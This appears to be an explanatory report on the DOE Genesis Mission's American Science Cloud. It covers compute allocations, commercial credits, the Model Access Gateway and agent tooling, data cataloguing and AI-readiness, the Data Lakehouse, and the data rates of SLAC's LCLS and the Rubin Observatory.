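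The Genesis half is 1.75 million node-hours a year. DOE announced 278 team awards in the summer, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). If OLCF divided the Genesis half equally among those teams, each would get about 6,300 node-hours, enough to keep one node busy for almost nine months. Many teams will not need Lux, and an equal split would be a poor way to run it. Still, a few teams that train large models could use up the whole share. A 400-node job would use 175,000 node-hours, a tenth of the year's Genesis total, in about 18 days.

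Security rules also affect which projects can use a machine. Frontier and Lux both accept export-controlled software and data. OLCF plans to add stricter controls on Lux, which would allow work with protected health information and technical data covered by US arms-export rules. Until then, a medical team with hours on Lux could not use them to work with identifiable patient records.

### What runs on commercial clouds

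AmSC connects with commercial clouds mainly through Amazon. By January 2026, the project had its development environment and MLflow, the tool that records training runs, on Amazon's servers. Staff had tested connections to MLflow from Argonne, Brookhaven, NERSC and Oak Ridge. The project had also used Amazon for its first tools for AI agents, including a chat page, a program for building agents and hosting for the software that connects agents to data and services. The Data Lakehouse, AmSC's store of curated tables, also keeps its data in Amazon storage.

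Most of this software needs to be available all the time but does not need thousands of GPUs, so a commercial cloud suits it. Jobs on a supercomputer have to wait for the scheduler, and the laboratories regularly take their machines down for maintenance. The prototype services for running AI models, which do need many GPUs, were at the three laboratory computing centres.

Amazon could become a place to run research jobs as well. AmSC staff had already connected it to the project's services through an extension of the IRI API, the interface the laboratories use. Roger Cass of Pacific Northwest and Jack Deslippe of Berkeley Lab lead the team for cloud providers. The project's goal for its first 12 months was to link laboratories and cloud providers in one "pre-production" environment, a version for testing before wider use.

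Oracle's role is different and involves the hardware. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) said that Lux would use Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its commercial cloud platform, but Lux is inside Oak Ridge's own computing centre and OLCF operates it for the department. Oracle is also a partner in Equinox and Solstice, and when Argonne announced those machines, Oracle promised DOE immediate access to Oracle's own AI computing.

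### Credits and what they can buy

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the programme's membership body. Wilkinson lists the largest commitments as $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, committed the remaining $700 million.

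In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments that partners made through the consortium. The October figure may include some of that money, so adding the two could count some pledges twice.

A compute credit is a prepaid right to use a company's service, up to a set dollar value at the company's prices. If a company charges $4 for an hour on one GPU, $1 million in credits buys 250,000 GPU-hours, and at $2 an hour it buys 500,000. The dollar value is therefore a poor measure of the amount of computing unless the price is known. Providing the computing usually costs the company less than the face value, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

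Researchers cannot use credits to hire a programmer, buy a detector or pay for electricity at Oak Ridge. Credits do not add hours on Frontier or Aurora, or give DOE a machine it can keep using after they run out. Commercial credits commonly expire, and some cover only certain products. A team that builds its software around one company's service may have to pay for that service or rewrite the software when its credits run out. Credits can still be very useful to a team that has no time on a DOE machine or needs a commercial model for a few months.

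"Tools" is an even looser category, and can include software licences and access to a company's models. IBM's pledge to Genesis is more specific. GovConWire reports that IBM will provide up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, or at most $10 million a year on average. These machines suit only a small part of the programme's work. The $2.4 billion total for the 11 companies has no such schedule, and it would be a mistake to read it as money that DOE can spend this year.

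A specialist in supercomputing has complained that AmSC has virtually nothing to do with commercial cloud providers. As a description of the software, this is wrong, because AmSC itself includes Amazon services, which were already in use for development and testing in January 2026. The pledges are much weaker evidence against the complaint, since the companies made them to the consortium and not to AmSC. Oracle's part in Lux and the Argonne machines is also weak evidence, because those machines belong to the wider Genesis programme.

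The large machines on AmSC belong to the national laboratories. Scientists need an allocation of hours to use them, and their jobs wait in a queue. This may surprise a scientist who expects a cloud to provide a machine within minutes of entering a credit card number or a grant code. The link to Amazon could shorten the wait for smaller jobs, but someone would have to pay Amazon for each hour, and credits from Nvidia or OpenAI would not necessarily cover the bill.

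## Access to AI models and agents

Researchers on the American Science Cloud (AmSC) can use an AI model by typing into a chat page or by sending requests from a program. Both routes go through AmSC's Model Access Gateway (MAG), which counts a team's use against its project's allowance. A team needs only one web address and one kind of key to use models from several companies. In late October 2026, the gateway was open only to teams with both a Genesis award and separate approval to use it.

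### From an account to an answer

The American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page and the project's other guides describe the following steps.

1. Each member of the team applies for an AmSC account.
2. The principal investigator registers the project in the myAmSC portal, using details from the approved award.
3. The other members ask to join the project in the portal. After approval they wait 15 minutes for the permissions to take effect, as the American Science Cloud advises.
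4. A member creates a personal access token, which serves as the key to the gateway.
5. The member saves the key in a setting on their own computer, outside any files that the team shares, and asks the gateway which models the project can use.
6. The member's program sends the gateway the key, the name of a model and a prompt, and gets the model's answer back.
7. AmSC deducts the usage from the project's allowance, which the team can check on a dashboard. Use of the chat page counts too.

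The Department of Energy's *OpenCode Setup Reference Card* (2026) explains how to connect OpenCode, a program that reads and edits code with the help of a model. It suggests asking a model to reply with "OK" as a test before any long session. The gateway accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so software written for either company's models can usually work with it after the user changes the address and key.

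The Department of Energy tells teams to confirm which project data they may use before they send their first prompt, since a key to the gateway does not allow them to send it whatever data they like.

### Which models the gateway serves

MAG gives access to large language models, which read and write text and code, and to embedding models. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search program can match "rare earths" with "lanthanides". The gateway also connects to servers that provide tools for agents.

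The OpenCode card, from July 2026, has nine example entries, which cover seven models:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at three settings, and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini;
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8;
- Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral;
- Amazon's Nova Pro 1;
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

This list is incomplete. The Department of Energy's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026), written for another program, uses GPT-5.6 in its example settings. The models also vary by project, and the department warns teams not to copy a model's name from a card without checking which models their own key can access.

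The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon on this list are closed, meaning customers can send them requests but cannot download them. Mistral and Meta have published the weights of theirs, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power, including a national laboratory, can run such an "open-weight" model.

### Open models on Argonne's computers

Argonne's computing centre, ALCF, runs open-weight models on its own hardware and lets researchers use them over the internet. The models include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, according to a May 2026 announcement on Business Wire. ALCF also offers computer vision models, models for particular sciences and Argonne's own AuroraGPT. Researchers from several other DOE laboratories can log in with their own lab's credentials. Genesis teams are among the users.

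Without such a service, a researcher who wanted to use a large open model would have to get time on a supercomputer, load the model and shut it down when the job ended. Salim (2026) explained at an Argonne training course that ALCF keeps popular models loaded for everyone, so their availability doesn't depend on any one user's jobs. Like MAG, the service accepts requests in the OpenAI and Anthropic formats.

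Less popular models take longer to respond. The ALCF documentation lists four states for a model. A "live" model can answer immediately. A request to an "offline" model makes it "queued" until a node is free, then "starting" while the node loads it into memory. A researcher who needs answers during an experiment should check the model's state beforehand.

Argonne's machines can also process text in bulk. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, handled 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes on 2,048 nodes of Aurora. Tokens here are the word fragments that language models work with, not access tokens. The run averaged about 670,000 tokens a second, or 325 per node. That speed is useful for extracting data from a large collection of papers, but few projects could get 2,048 nodes for routine questions.

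Argonne's service started separately from AmSC. In its annual report for 2025, ALCF said the service "will" be a key tool for the cloud, so a login to one may not work for the other.

### ModCon's scientific models

ModCon, the laboratories' consortium for scientific AI, works on models that no company is likely to sell, such as one for steering a particle accelerator. Sixteen early teams helped set the requirements for the Genesis platform. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026) lists them as follows.

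| Team | Lead laboratory | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AIForHPC | Argonne | Writing and adapting scientific software |
| Microelectronics | Argonne | AI-assisted chip design |
| AlphaFold for Microelectronics | Argonne | Microelectronics; AlphaFold is a model that predicts protein structures |
| AI4Quantum | Argonne | Algorithms for quantum computers |
| COMB-FLOW | Argonne | Combustion and fluid flow |
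| CM2US | Argonne | Critical minerals and materials |
| Quarks to Cosmos | Argonne | Particle physics and cosmology |
| AXESS | Fermilab | Microelectronics for extreme environments |
| Prometheus | Idaho | Nuclear power plants |
| SYNAPS-I | Berkeley Lab | X-ray light sources |
| MOAT | Berkeley Lab | Particle accelerators |
| GridAI | National Laboratory of the Rockies | The power grid |
| MAIQMag / QCAD | Oak Ridge | Two-dimensional quantum magnets |
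| FAMOUS | Pacific Northwest | Biological systems |
| Fusion-FM | Princeton Plasma Physics | Magnetic fusion |
| ISAAC | SLAC | Scientific user facilities |

Much of this work uses AI models other than chatbots. When ModCon asked the teams what they most needed from AI research, the most common answer, from seven teams, was better surrogates. A surrogate is a model trained on the results of a slow simulation to predict what the simulation would produce. It can test thousands of designs quickly. The team then runs the full simulation on the best few, because a surrogate can be badly wrong about designs unlike those in its training data.

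ModCon also uses the term "self-improving" narrowly, for a model that is updated with new data but does not redesign itself. Congress left the term undefined. ModCon's software for this, APEIRON, compares a scientific model's predictions with new measurements and starts further training on the new data if the two diverge, for example because an instrument has changed.

By April 2026 ModCon had collected more than 330 "cards" for models and agents. A card describes what a model does, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it fails. The collection includes models from outside DOE. Researchers may not be able to run every model that has a card through AmSC.

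### The open-weight model DOE has promised

DOE announced Genesis-Science-1, its first open-weight model for Genesis, on 7 August 2026. FedScoop reported that month that the model was still under development, although a line in the announcement beginning "By releasing models with open-weights" could suggest it was already out.

Arcee AI, the US company building the model with DOE, describes it as "trillion-parameter-class" and has promised to release it by the end of 2026. The largest model in Arcee's existing Trinity family has 400 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte of memory, so most researchers would need a laboratory or a cloud company to run the model for them.

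Arcee handles the computing and training. DOE's scientists are to choose problems, supply data and judge the results. In August, DOE was still asking universities, companies and laboratories for training material, including scientific text, code and worked examples by experts. Selected contributors had until 28 August to deliver data for the first stage of training and until 14 September for the later stage, which left little time for a release in 2026. DOE's page for the initiative has no test results and no list of the datasets used to train the model, so it cannot yet be compared with the models on the gateway. Arcee has promised a technical report with the weights.

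The Department of Energy says it wants open weights so that a laboratory can run the model inside its own network, adapt it to a specialised field and keep the same version for years. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, and other scientists may then be unable to repeat a result that depended on it. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that another US company, Reflection AI, will supply open-weight models to the laboratories. It also quotes the stronger claim that scientific discovery is impossible on a closed model. The laboratories' own work contradicts this, since their coding assistants and agents often run on closed Claude and GPT models.

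### How an agent uses tools

A language model only produces text. To search a catalogue or run a simulation, it needs an agent, which is a program that prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. A laboratory can set up an MCP server for its simulation code once, and any agent that follows the protocol can then use the code, with permission.

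In this hypothetical example of normal MCP use, a researcher wants datasets on rare-earth elements in coal ash, a possible source of critical minerals.

1. The agent asks a catalogue's MCP server what tools it has. The server returns the name of a search tool, a description and the inputs it accepts.
2. The agent sends the researcher's request and this description to a model, through MAG.
3. The model replies with an instruction to call the search tool with the phrase "rare earth elements coal ash".
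4. The agent checks that the researcher has allowed this tool and passes the call to the server, which runs the search.
5. The server returns matching records, each with a title, an identifier, a location and access rules. The agent adds them to the conversation and sends it back to the model.
6. If there are few matches, the model can ask for another search, perhaps for "lanthanides" and "fly ash". Otherwise it writes a shortlist.
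7. The researcher opens the records, checks the units and methods, and decides which data to request.

The model might invent a plausible dataset in step 6. The agent can catch this by rejecting any identifier that the server did not return, but it has no similar way to catch a good dataset it missed because the owner described it badly.

Agents can also use up an allowance quickly, because the program normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the twentieth request contains 40,000, and the 20 requests total 420,000. Some companies charge less for repeated text, but a single question still costs far less than a task with many steps.

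Simulations work in the same way. In a March 2026 demonstration by MOAT, the accelerator team, a model retrieved relevant documents, wrote a plan and called simulation tools through MCP. The results could include a computer-aided design file, and a person supervised each round. Lawrence Livermore's MADA, a program for building teams of agents, has one agent that manages computing jobs and another that sets up fluid simulations and analyses the results. The sample session in DOE's MADA card is weaker evidence that this works through the gateway, because the user only asks which tools are available and the model comes from a different provider, called "livai".

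The Department of Energy (DOE) advises teams to start with the least autonomy that will solve the problem. For a single catalogue search, an ordinary search page may be enough. If a team uses a coding assistant, DOE recommends a first task in which the assistant can read files but cannot change them or run commands.

### Working and planned functions

The American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* says MAG provides agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluations. But MAG's own page, in a version from late October 2026, listed all three as "planned but not yet active". The MAG page is the better guide because it separates these functions from the chat page and basic agent builder that teams could already use.

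In the meantime, teams can run agents, but they have to install the agent software themselves and use MAG only to reach the model. In the coal-ash example, a team would also have to find or build the MCP server for the catalogue. ModCon has published some reusable parts, including Genesis Skills, a set of written instructions and tools that teach coding assistants particular scientific procedures. In late November, the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page still listed the instructions for adding a team's own agents and models to the platform as "upcoming".

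| Function | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| MAG chat page, basic agent builder and requests from programs | Working for approved teams, October 2026 |
| Argonne's inference service | Working, August 2026 |
| Agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluations in MAG | Planned, October 2026 |
| APEIRON, for updating scientific models | Software built; large-scale deployment in progress, April 2026 |
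| AI Discovery Engine, for planning work with DOE's models and agents in plain language | Not yet hosted on AmSC, April 2026 |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Under development, August 2026 |

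## How laboratory data are catalogued and prepared for AI

An agent searching for data on rare earths in coal ash can find only datasets that someone has described, and a model can learn only from files its software can read. Much laboratory data lacks a description or a readable format because the scientists who collected it wanted to answer a particular question and already knew what the numbers meant.

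An outsider can do little with a file of ten million readings from a temperature sensor if nobody wrote down the units or the sensor's position. The file may be in a format that only the instrument's own software can open. The readings may be raw voltages, which can be converted to temperatures only with calibration constants from another database. A company that helped pay for the experiment may also have rights over the results, with no note of this in the file.

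These faults are easy to miss because a program could still load all ten million numbers and train a model on them. *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from protein research. Training files represent each amino acid by a number, and in one scheme 21 stands for a gap in the sequence. Software that uses 20 for the gap corrupts the training without giving an error message.

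### AI-ready data and the FAIR principles

The American Science Cloud defines AI-ready data as clean, validated and machine-readable data with enough metadata to train a model. Metadata are information about a dataset, such as its source, units, owner and access rules. The definition does not require a single format for every science. It also does not specify how much metadata is enough, since that depends on the model. Climate data averaged over squares 150 kilometres wide may be ready for a model of global weather patterns but useless for one that predicts thunderstorms.

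AmSC's data services are also meant to promote the FAIR principles, according to ORNL. These are a widely used standard for research data, published in 2016. The letters stand for:

- **Findable:** each dataset has a permanent identifier and a description in a searchable index.
- **Accessible:** people and programs can retrieve it by a standard method, after logging in if necessary.
- **Interoperable:** it uses shared formats and vocabulary, so that software can combine it with other data.
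- **Reusable:** it comes with terms of use and a record of how scientists produced it.

A dataset can be "accessible" in the FAIR sense even if only a dozen people may open it, as long as the conditions for access are clear.

A large, working experiment can fall far short of this standard. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) assessed GlueX, an experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia that fires high-energy photons at protons to study the force that binds quarks. GlueX fully met none of the 15 FAIR principles, partly met five and failed ten.

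GlueX had plenty of metadata, including one database of running conditions and another of calibrations. But its data files had no permanent identifiers, so neither database could link to the files it described. Physicists found files by knowing how the collaboration named its folders. The lack of identifiers is a matter of fact, but the scores are one paper's judgement of a single experiment.

FAIR data may still be unfit for training, because a dataset with an identifier, a licence and a public format can have half its values missing. Panta and colleagues therefore drew up 26 criteria for AI-readiness and looked for software that could measure them. Three existing packages together covered only ten of the criteria well. Some of the default settings were also wrong for physics. One package fails a dataset if its rarest class is less than a tenth the size of its largest, but physicists often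 look for processes far rarer than that.

*Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of data readiness. Two of AmSC's leaders, Arjun Shankar and Sarp Oral, are co-authors. Data start out raw. Scientists then clean them, convert them to a standard format, add labels (such as the moment when a plasma became unstable), and calculate the quantities the model will use. At the top level, software does all of this automatically, divides the data into sets for training and testing, and packs them into files that many processors can read at once.

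### The Data Catalog

AmSC's Data Catalog, built on the open-source catalogue program OpenMetadata, is meant to help users find datasets. AmSC's *Data Catalog* page calls it a "catalog of catalogs" because it combines the lists that laboratories and other partners already keep. Most of the data stay where they are, and each entry gives a dataset's location and how to access it.

A laboratory's program can "push" a new entry to the AmSC catalogue by calling its API, or an OpenMetadata connector can "pull" entries from the laboratory's own catalogue. Pushing suits an experiment whose datasets should be listed as soon as they exist. Pulling takes less effort once the connector works, but changes to the laboratory's catalogue don't appear in AmSC's until the connector next runs.

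The Department of Energy's *data management* guidance for Genesis teams leaves responsibility for the data with the programmes, facilities and laboratories, not AmSC. Data owners or stewards at each partner manage their own catalogue entries. The catalogue is to enforce a minimal schema, a short list of fields that every entry must have. This makes it easy for a laboratory to join, but an entry can meet the requirement and still lack the information a scientist needs to judge whether the data would suit a particular model.

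The Genesis data team plans to add more detail in layers. Grisham (2026), in *DOE Data Days 2026*, describes three:

| Layer | Contents | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue metadata | Standard fields that software can search | Software, where possible |
| Data card | Background, file structure, methods and terms of reuse | Software or people |
| Datasheet | Intended use, limitations and knowledge that experts usually pass on by word of mouth | People, perhaps from an AI draft |

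Only the most valuable published datasets would get a datasheet. Genesis uses the term "xCards" for its cards for data, models, agents and tools, according to the Department of Energy's *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science*. AmSC planned to support xCards in the catalogue by mid-September 2026.

AmSC plans to base access on a dataset's classification and the user's AmSC projects. These classifications are labels in OpenMetadata, such as one for personal data. They are separate from the government's system for classifying secrets and apply only to unclassified data. For example, a company's battery measurements could be labelled "proprietary" so that only members of an approved project could open them. AmSC scheduled the labels for 1 October 2026.

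Both data and computers need a rating. For medical records, the American Science Cloud plans to check whether the user may see the data and whether the user has access to a machine approved for that data.

Labels on individual datasets cannot deal with what Grisham calls "mosaic effects", in which harmless datasets reveal something sensitive when combined. For example, one dataset might give an alloy's composition and another the temperatures at which a factory treats it, and together they could disclose a trade secret. An agent that searches dozens of catalogues in a minute makes such combinations more likely. Grisham lists mosaic effects among the problems Genesis still has to solve, along with reaching agreements on who may use which data.

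By January 2026, AmSC had a working prototype of the catalogue with datasets from its partners. In ORNL's demonstration, a user asked an agent which datasets were relevant to critical minerals. In May, Childers described the catalogue as a central register for all DOE data, which seems to describe its purpose rather than its contents. The catalogue was open only to early users.

AmSC has not published the number of datasets in the catalogue or their total size. The closest figures are in ORNL's January slides, which list "exabytes" of scientific data and "multiple petabytes" of curated data for DOE's accelerator-based user facilities. For example, if the facilities had two exabytes in all and ten petabytes of curated data, the curated share would be 0.5%. The slides' figures are loose estimates of what the facilities hold, and AmSC may have catalogued much less.

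### The Data Lakehouse

After curating a dataset, a team can put it in AmSC's Data Lakehouse. A lakehouse adds the tables of a "data warehouse," which users can query, to a "data lake," a large, cheap store that keeps files in whatever form they arrive.

The American Science Cloud's *Data Lakehouse* page describes a system that stores data in Parquet files on Amazon's S3 storage service. Apache Iceberg, which AWS (2025) calls an open-source table format, tracks which files make up each table. When someone adds data, Iceberg creates a new list of files and can keep the old one, so a team can record which version it used for training and return to it later. Amazon's Glue service lists the tables, and a connector passes that list to the Data Catalog. Scientists can add data with a Python library, and agents can query the tables through an MCP server.

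Parquet stores a table by column. A table of 100 million particle collisions, with 50 eight-byte measurements of each, would take up 40 gigabytes. A file organised by row instead stores all 50 measurements of one collision, then all 50 of the next. A physicist who wants the average energy at each beam setting needs only two of the 50 columns, but the computer has to read nearly the whole file to get them, which takes 20 seconds at two gigabytes a second.

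Parquet stores the values in each column together, so the computer reads only the two columns it needs. These total 1.6 gigabytes and take 0.8 seconds to read. Parquet can also record the lowest and highest values in each block of data. If the blocks are in date order and the physicist wants one day out of 100, the computer can skip about 99% of the remaining data. Similar values also compress well when stored next to each other.

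Because Parquet stores data by column, a program that needs every measurement of a single collision must read from 50 places in the file, instead of one place in a row-based file.

Tables also suit images and waveforms poorly. A detector image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, takes up eight megabytes. A table with one row for each pixel would need the image number and the pixel's position and brightness. At ten bytes a row, the image would grow to 40 megabytes before compression, and software would have to reassemble it before a model could detect shapes in it. A curator could put the entire image in one cell, but an ordinary query could not search inside it.

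Formats designed for grids work better for such data. Zarr, for example, divides a large array into blocks that many processors can read at once. In a climate test by Wilkinson and colleagues, 32 parallel readers loaded data from Zarr about three times as fast as from NPZ, a common Python format. Zarr does not work for protein sequences of different lengths because it needs arrays of a uniform shape.

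A sensible arrangement is to leave images in their own files and use the lakehouse to store a table of their dates, samples, instrument settings and locations. AmSC lists support for "multi-modal data", such as images combined with text, as still to be decided. It has not published the lakehouse's size, and only early users have access.

### From a detector file to a curated table

GlueX is a useful example because ORNL named the experiment's data among AmSC's first uses. The experiment already carries out the first three steps below, and the last two are based on AmSC's design.

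| Step | Who does it | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The detector's data-acquisition system | Raw files, grouped into runs, and a log of conditions such as beam energy | Events that the detector's trigger rejects |
| Reconstruction | Detector experts supply calibrations; the collaboration's software applies them | Particle tracks, energy deposits and collision points | Individual detector signals |
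| Selection | The physicist who requests the data | A table of events that fit one type of reaction | Events outside the physicist's limits |
| Curation | Physicists explain the fields; ModCon supplies checking tools | A flat table with units and checked values | Links between particles, and often the uncertainty of each measurement |
| Registration | Jefferson Lab's data steward | A lakehouse table and a catalogue entry with access rules | Any context that nobody put in the entry |

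The raw files still exist after reconstruction, so a later team can go back to them if it knows exactly what the earlier team did, but this is hard to establish. GlueX never overwrites an old calibration, but to recover the one a job used, a physicist must know the run, the branch of the calibration database and the time. The earlier team's reasons for rejecting events may be recorded only in analysis code or on an internal wiki.

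The most damaging gap is missing measurement uncertainties. GlueX measures a photon's energy to within about 5–6% divided by the square root of the energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). For a 4 GeV photon, that is 2.5–3%, or roughly 0.1 GeV. If the table lists only "4.00", a model will treat that value as exact.

Panta and colleagues found no complete set of these uncertainties. Some were in published papers, some were in simulation code, and some were known only to detector experts. Of the 682 types of table in the calibration database, 43 appeared to deal with resolution or efficiency, and most of those were settings for simulations. Published values can also go out of date, as they did when GlueX upgraded one of its energy detectors. An automated analysis cannot ask a colleague which value applies, as a physicist can. Panta and colleagues consider a shared set of uncertainty tables their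 most valuable recommendation, but nobody had built one by September 2026.

GlueX was closer to solving the identifier problem. Jefferson Lab already ran a catalogue called Rucio for another project and was extending it to GlueX. A prototype registered each file as the detector wrote it and recorded which run it came from. In May, *AmSC and Nuclear Physics at Jefferson Lab* (Lersch, 2026) listed data catalogues and preprocessing tools among the AmSC services that experiments like GlueX could use.

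### The Joint Genome Institute's lakehouse

Biologists at DOE facilities have had a shared lakehouse since before AmSC existed. The Joint Genome Institute (JGI) at Berkeley Lab sequences and analyses DNA for more than 2,500 users a year, according to Berkeley Lab's *AI is data hungry* (2025). Its users also need data from other DOE biology and environmental programmes, whose thousands of separate resources had different search pages and ways of describing samples.

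In October 2024, JGI began a pilot with an earth science repository, a microbiome data project and a molecular science laboratory. By December the team had a first shared lakehouse, which drew on work by KBase, DOE's platform for biological data and analysis. Berkeley Lab reports that researchers had a common search page by June 2025 and that AI assistants could use the system through MCP by August. That took ten months with four organisations in related fields. AmSC has to do something similar for particle physics, power grids and fusion as well.

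JGI's own lakehouse has 651 tables, according to skills.sh's *jgi lakehouse*, a guide for AI agents. The tables contain metadata and annotations, which are notes on what parts of a genome do, while the DNA sequences are in ordinary files. A researcher might query the tables for bacteria from acidic soils, then use each genome's identification number to fetch its files. The same approach would suit X-ray images.

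The biology programmes ask for detailed descriptions. Berkeley Lab's *BER Data Registry* has more than 40 fields for each data source, including its owner, access level, update schedule and the places and dates it covers. KBase lets each programme make its data public, private or embargoed, and can restrict single columns or rows of a table. For instance, an ecologist could share measurements from soil samples but hide the column with their exact locations until a paper comes out. Scientists can still search across all the programmes, within the limits each one sets.

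Shared software did not settle what the data meant. Fagnan, JGI's chief information officer and a member of AmSC's science council, says in *Towards an Integrated Biological and Environmental Data Infrastructure* (2025) that the first 80% of the work is easy and the last 20% needs a collective effort. Descriptions of samples are especially hard to reconcile. If one team recorded a depth of 10 centimetres and another wrote "topsoil", no program can work out the second depth, so someone has to ask the people who took the sample, if they can still be found.

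### The cost in scientists' time

Brewer and colleagues report that, according to a 2019 DOE workshop, fusion scientists spend more than 70% of their time on data curation. For people who develop AI models, Wilkinson and colleagues put the share at 70–80% of project effort. Both figures are rough because they come from practitioners' accounts of their work, not measured hours.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Oak Ridge wrote a program called REDI to automate much of the preparation. For a familiar type of data, one command runs the whole process. They tested it on climate, protein, materials and fusion data, and in three of the four cases the computer spent most of its time reading or writing files. The climate run took 622 seconds, including 428 spent writing the output. A companion program checks the metadata and can publish them to OpenMetadata, the software behind AmSC's catalogue.

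Deciding what the program should do is the slow part, and a wrong decision can throw away information. In the climate test, REDI converted temperatures from a grid of 192 by 288 cells to one of 128 by 256, which has 41% fewer cells. The results matched a reference dataset on the same coarser grid to about 0.01 degrees, which shows that REDI did the conversion correctly but not that the conversion preserved the original detail. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that this step may not suit high-resolution models. For unfamiliar data, REDI only proposes a plan, and the scientist makes the choice.

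A general coding agent could write the whole procedure itself, but it can make mistakes that inflate a model's score. For example, software usually subtracts the average from measurements to put them on a common scale. If the agent calculates that average from all the data, including the part set aside for testing, the model is trained with a little information about the test data. REDI gives agents ready-made steps to reduce this risk.

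Context is easier to record while an experiment is running than afterwards. Panta and colleagues point out that the programs that start GlueX's processing jobs already have the input files, software versions and calibration settings, and could save them with little extra work. According to *MPEX AI Digital Twins* (2026), Oak Ridge's MPEX fusion project plans to organise its measurements and simulations under one standard layout and release a curated database through AmSC. It will begin with data from a prototype of the machine.

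Older data still need curation. The laboratories have decades of files, and some of the people who could explain them have retired. Current staff have to do this work, often to benefit a team elsewhere, and it takes time from their own research unless a project pays for those hours.

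## SLAC's data: X-ray experiments and the Rubin Observatory

SLAC, a national laboratory in California that Stanford University runs for the Department of Energy, published an overview of its Genesis work in June 2026. Stanford also published the article as *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation*. In it, Chris Tassone, who leads SLAC's energy sciences work, said the laboratory hosts "two of the biggest scientific data producers on Earth". They are the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser, and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile whose US data centre is at SLAC.

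According to the article, LCLS will generate up to 40 terabytes of data a second, and Rubin's data will add up to 30 petabytes over ten years. At that rate, LCLS would match Rubin's ten-year total in 12.5 minutes. The Rubin figure agrees well with technical sources, but the LCLS figure is a theoretical maximum, far above any rate the machine has reached.

### What LCLS measures

LCLS accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets, which make them wiggle and give off X-rays. Each X-ray pulse lasts at most about 500 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), which is short enough to capture atoms as they move.

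In a crystallography experiment, an X-ray pulse hits a tiny crystal and a camera records the pattern of X-rays that its atoms scatter. The pulse destroys the crystal, so every image needs a new crystal. A full dataset can take up to 100,000 crystals, according to Nicholas Sauter and David Mittan-Moreau of Berkeley Lab in SLAC's workshop brief, *Productive, Performant Software for Large Scale Scientific Data Analysis* (2025). Scientists can also start a chemical reaction with a flash of light just before the X-ray pulse. By varying the delay, they get images of successive stages of the reaction.

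More pulses per second mean faster experiments. At 120 pulses a second, 100,000 images take 14 minutes even if every pulse hits a crystal. At 35,000 a second they would take three seconds.

LCLS has two accelerators. The original, from 2009, fires 120 pulses a second. The second, a superconducting machine built for an upgrade called LCLS-II, is designed for up to a million pulses a second. *LCLS-II Status and Plans* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that it delivered 33,000 pulses a second to users for most of 2025 and ran stably at 93,000 in a demonstration. SLAC shut it down at the end of 2025 to install the next upgrade, LCLS-II-HE. Experiments can use only the original accelerator until the superconducting one restarts, which SLAC expects in early 2027.

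The new upgrade should also produce more data per pulse, because it will bring the fast beam to experiments that use the largest cameras. An X-ray needs an energy of about 12.4 kiloelectronvolts (keV) to have a wavelength of one ångström, roughly the distance between atoms. LCLS-II was designed to reach 5 keV at its high pulse rate, and SLAC's *LCLS-II-HE* page gives a target of at least 13 keV. The high-energy beam should arrive in late 2027, according to *Groundbreaking instrument back online, marking a key milestone in high-energy upgrade*.

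### From 40 terabytes a second to a zettabyte

Forty terabytes a second, divided among a million pulses, is 40 megabytes a pulse. That is a believable size for one image, since a camera with 20 million pixels and two bytes per pixel would produce exactly that. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the yearly total would be:

40 × 10¹² bytes × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10²¹ bytes, or 1.26 zettabytes.

LCLS would reach that figure only if it fired a million pulses a second all year, took a 20-megapixel image of each one and kept every image.

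SLAC does not have a camera that fast. The largest ones planned for the next few years have 16 megapixels and take 35,000 images a second, producing about one terabyte a second, according to *Lossy Compression of Scientific Data* (2025). Ruckman, Alnajjar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Firmware Architecture for the ePixUHR Detector Enabling 35-kHz X-ray Imaging* that in May 2026 the team had finished a one-megapixel version for bench tests and had until the end of the year to deliver a four-megapixel one. The team's long-term plan includes cameras that read out full images 100,000 to a million times a second, with development running to 2029. It is therefore conceivable that detectors will produce tens of terabytes a second, but this is years away.

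The article may also have confused bits with bytes. Quijano's *WekaIO Overview* lists a peak of "5Tibps" for the upgraded LCLS, and five terabytes are forty terabits. But "Tibps" could mean either bits or bytes, so this is only a guess.

More realistic assumptions shrink the yearly total quickly.

| Assumption | Data in a year |
|---|---|
| 40 terabytes a second, all year | 1.26 zettabytes |
| 1 terabyte a second, all year | 32 exabytes |
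| 1 terabyte a second, 5% of the year | 1.6 exabytes |
| The same, after a tenfold reduction | 160 petabytes |

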